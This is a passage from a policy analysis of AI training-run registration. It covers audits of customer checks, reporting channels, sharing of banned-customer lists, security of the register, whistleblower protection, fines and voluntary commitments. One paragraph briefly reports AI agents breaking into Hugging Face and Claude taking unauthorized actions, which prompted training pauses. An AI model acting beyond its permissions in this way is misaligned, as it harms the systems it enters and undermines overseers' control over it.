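Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks alleges that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get such rules passed.

Large companies can benefit from rules that small ones cannot afford. The paperwork for registration would hardly have this effect, since the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that it would take each company about 330 hours a year, and start-ups below the threshold would file nothing. Stronger responses could, because a delay costing $72 million would be an annoyance to Google but could ruin a company attempting its first frontier run. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's audits and evaluations, which would impose a cost on a start-up just as it reaches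 the frontier. How much that matters depends on the threshold and on who pays, neither of which OpenAI specifies.

Customer checks can also favour incumbents. A new developer may have to build a verification system before it can offer restricted capabilities, while Anthropic and OpenAI already have one. An independent body that verified customers for every developer would remove most of this advantage.

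Companies can also influence a regulator less visibly, by supplying its expertise. If CAISI learns how to test models from the companies that make them, it may come to share their view of which risks matter. Khan recommends that the agency propose rule changes in public, invite comments and give reasons, as American administrative law requires for binding rules. It should also have its own policy staff, so that it does more than approve companies' drafts.

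Sacks is right that Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but that interest does not always seem to favor strict rules. The October draft, for example, would have made it harder for the government to stop any developer, including Anthropic. A company can benefit from weakening a regulator or from inviting one, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a particular rule is good.

### Who would supervise customer checks

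American examiners inspect how banks check their customers and can penalise those that do it badly. AI developers face no close equivalent of this oversight. The options again range from weak to strong. A developer could publish its procedure, hire an auditor to test it, or answer to a regulator that sets minimum standards and can close a restricted-access programme that fails to meet them.

The value of an audit depends on the standard it applies. Khan notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, auditors would test whether a developer follows its own framework. If that framework promised "appropriate" customer checks, a developer that asked customers only for an email address might pass. Under Anthropic's June framework, independent evaluators would gather information about safeguards and publish their own assessment of the risks. They could judge customer checks as one of those safeguards, though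 Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

Auditors also have an incentive to please the developers who hire them. The October draft allowed evaluators to certify themselves, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in June, when it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund.

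A good auditor would test the developer's checks as well as read its documents. It could send in false applicants, as MIT researchers did with suppliers of synthetic DNA. If an auditor made 20 applications in the style of Tarnbrook, the fictional security firm with a hidden owner, and the developer approved 10% of such applicants, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Any approval would give the auditor a specific failure to show the developer's managers.

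### Who receives the reports

A bank sends its suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. The law protects the bank from being sued over a report and forbids it from warning the customer. A developer that wants to report a customer has to choose among the police, a cybersecurity agency and an intelligence service.

In its June framework, Anthropic proposes official channels for developers to report distillation attacks to the responsible agency and to one another. It also wants a government office that combines developers' reports of misuse with other intelligence on cyberattacks, and separate two-way channels for biological and other mass-casualty threats. A single office that received all these reports and passed them to the right specialists would be simpler for developers, and its staff would be more likely to notice when the same person had approached several companies.

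Developers should send the office evidence of harmful conduct, such as the use of a stolen identity document or an attempt to build a working weapon. They should not report every refusal, because many refused applicants are honest.

### Sharing lists of banned customers

Whether developers may share such lists depends on what the lists contain and what the recipients do with them. Describing a method, such as fraudsters' use of a particular kind of forged licence, is fairly safe because it identifies no customer. Sharing names is riskier, and agreeing that nobody will serve a named customer is riskiest, since American antitrust law can treat a joint refusal to deal as an illegal boycott. Developers reduce that risk if each decides for itself what to do with the information.

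Privacy law also limits what developers can share about their users. In the EU, a list of banned people is personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis for sharing it and must generally let those people see and correct their entries. The US Stored Communications Act, where it applies, protects message contents more strictly than account records. It also restricts giving account records to the government more than giving them to another company, which complicates a scheme that depends on reports to officials.

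Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act solves part of this problem for banks. Financial institutions that notify FinCEN can share information about suspected money launderers and terrorists with one another, and the law protects them from liability. In its June framework, Anthropic asks for a similar legal safe harbour for sharing vetting practices, distillation defences and threat intelligence. It also wants antitrust exemptions for sharing intelligence about biological and similar threats. Anthropic does not specify whether "threat intelligence" includes the names of banned customers, which a statute would need to settle.

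Developers can already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that plans to include some outsiders, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. If the forum circulated customers' names, one mistake could cut an innocent customer off from several companies' models. Each name should therefore come with the reason for listing it, the strength of the evidence and an expiry date, and the company that listed it should handle appeals.

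### Keeping the register from spies

A foreign intelligence service with access to a national register of training runs would learn which companies to watch, when each will have new weights and how well each protects them. It could steal all of this from one office, whereas now it has to investigate five companies.

The surest way for an authority to protect confidential information is to hold less of it. The register needs the dates, the compute total and a contact. A detailed description of Larkfield's security could stay at Larkfield, where officials would read it without taking a copy. Anthropic's June framework would forbid outside evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. The same rule would suit most officials who handle registrations. The authority could also log who opens each entry and delete details it no longer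 needs.

Too much secrecy would defeat the register's purpose. If the government classified every filing, specialists without a security clearance could not read the filings, and nobody could warn a hospital or power company about what was coming. Khan thinks passing on classified information may be much harder than gathering it. A workable compromise is to write the warning separately from the filing, so that officials can tell a power company to finish its security repairs by June without naming Larkfield.

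The public would need some way to judge whether the office does its work. The office could publish how many filings it received in a year, how many came late, and how quickly it replied. With only a handful of frontier developers, even these totals might reveal something about one company, so waiting a year to publish them would be sensible.

### Employees and penalties

Anthropic's June framework would require developers to maintain anonymous internal channels for employees to report violations, forbid retaliation against people who report in good faith to the authorities, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. The company says it already has an anonymous channel for violations of its own safety policy. Internal channels help little if the managers who read the complaints also hid a training run.

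Legal protection also has to cover whistleblowers who report an unregistered run. OpenAI's blueprint ties its whistleblower provisions to "severe risk", and Khan finds that it never defines the term. An engineer may know that Larkfield did not register a run but be unable to show that the model is dangerous. A registration law should explicitly protect that engineer, whether or not the model later causes harm.

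Fines have to be large enough to deter concealment even when the chance of being caught is small. Larkfield's planned run would take 104 million chip-hours, worth about $210 million at $2 each. A fine of $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's law, would be less than half a percent of that. If hiding the run were worth $20 million to the company and the authority discovered one hidden run in five, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to make concealment unprofitable. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, which could be that large. The fine for a late form should be far smaller than the fine for a false one, or developers would be afraid to correct their mistakes.

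### Developers in other countries

A government can punish a foreign developer only if the developer wants something the government controls, such as access to customers, chips or data centres. An American registry could cover a French company that rents chips in Texas, but the United States could not compel a Chinese company to register if it trains on its own chips in China and publishes the weights.

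Amodei would deal with China more by denying it technology than by registering its training runs. He would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection of model weights and action against distillation. These measures might keep Chinese developers behind, but they would not reveal what those developers were training.

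Friendly governments could share the work. If Larkfield were an American company that trained in Norway and sold in Germany, three authorities might want its plans. They could agree on one form and let Larkfield file it with the American authority, which would pass on what the others need. Each additional copy would give spies another target, so a partner might receive only the date and the compute total.

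Rivals also have reasons to exchange a little information. The White House has announced an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but such a hotline covers what has already gone wrong. The closest precedent for announcing plans is a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. But each side could watch the other's launches, while neither the United States nor China can reliably see a training run inside the other's data centres.

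### What a voluntary promise would be worth

There is no clear public record of a frontier developer promising to register its large training runs. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that companies could publicly commit to this. Its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, but the sections on risk assessment, information sharing and public reporting contain no promise to register planned runs with a government.

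Developers have a mixed record on other promises. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and had begun to do so by the end of November. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also slowed some of its training after the summer's incidents but disclosed this only afterwards, whereas a government would want to hear about such a change at the time.

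The most relevant case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. The company revised the policy in February 2026, and Firstpost reported the change under the title *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. A source told reporters that the timing had nothing to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that month. Anthropic changed a central promise without needing any regulator's approval. According to Parekh, it also calls its newest measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

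A promise to register would be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because pausing lets competitors get ahead and filing a form does not. The burden of filing also does not grow as the race gets closer. But a company could still drop the promise just before the one run it did not want to discuss. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that broke its commitment could put the public at risk.

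More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their letter within hours, according to Fortune (2026). As a much smaller first step, each company could publish a commitment to notify CAISI 60 days before any training run above a stated size, have its outside evaluators confirm every year that it had reported every such run, and promise a year's warning before withdrawing.

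Anthropic has already come close to announcing a run in advance. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not finished. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The public therefore knows the earliest start date of a frontier training run, but not its planned compute or the capabilities Anthropic expects the model to have.
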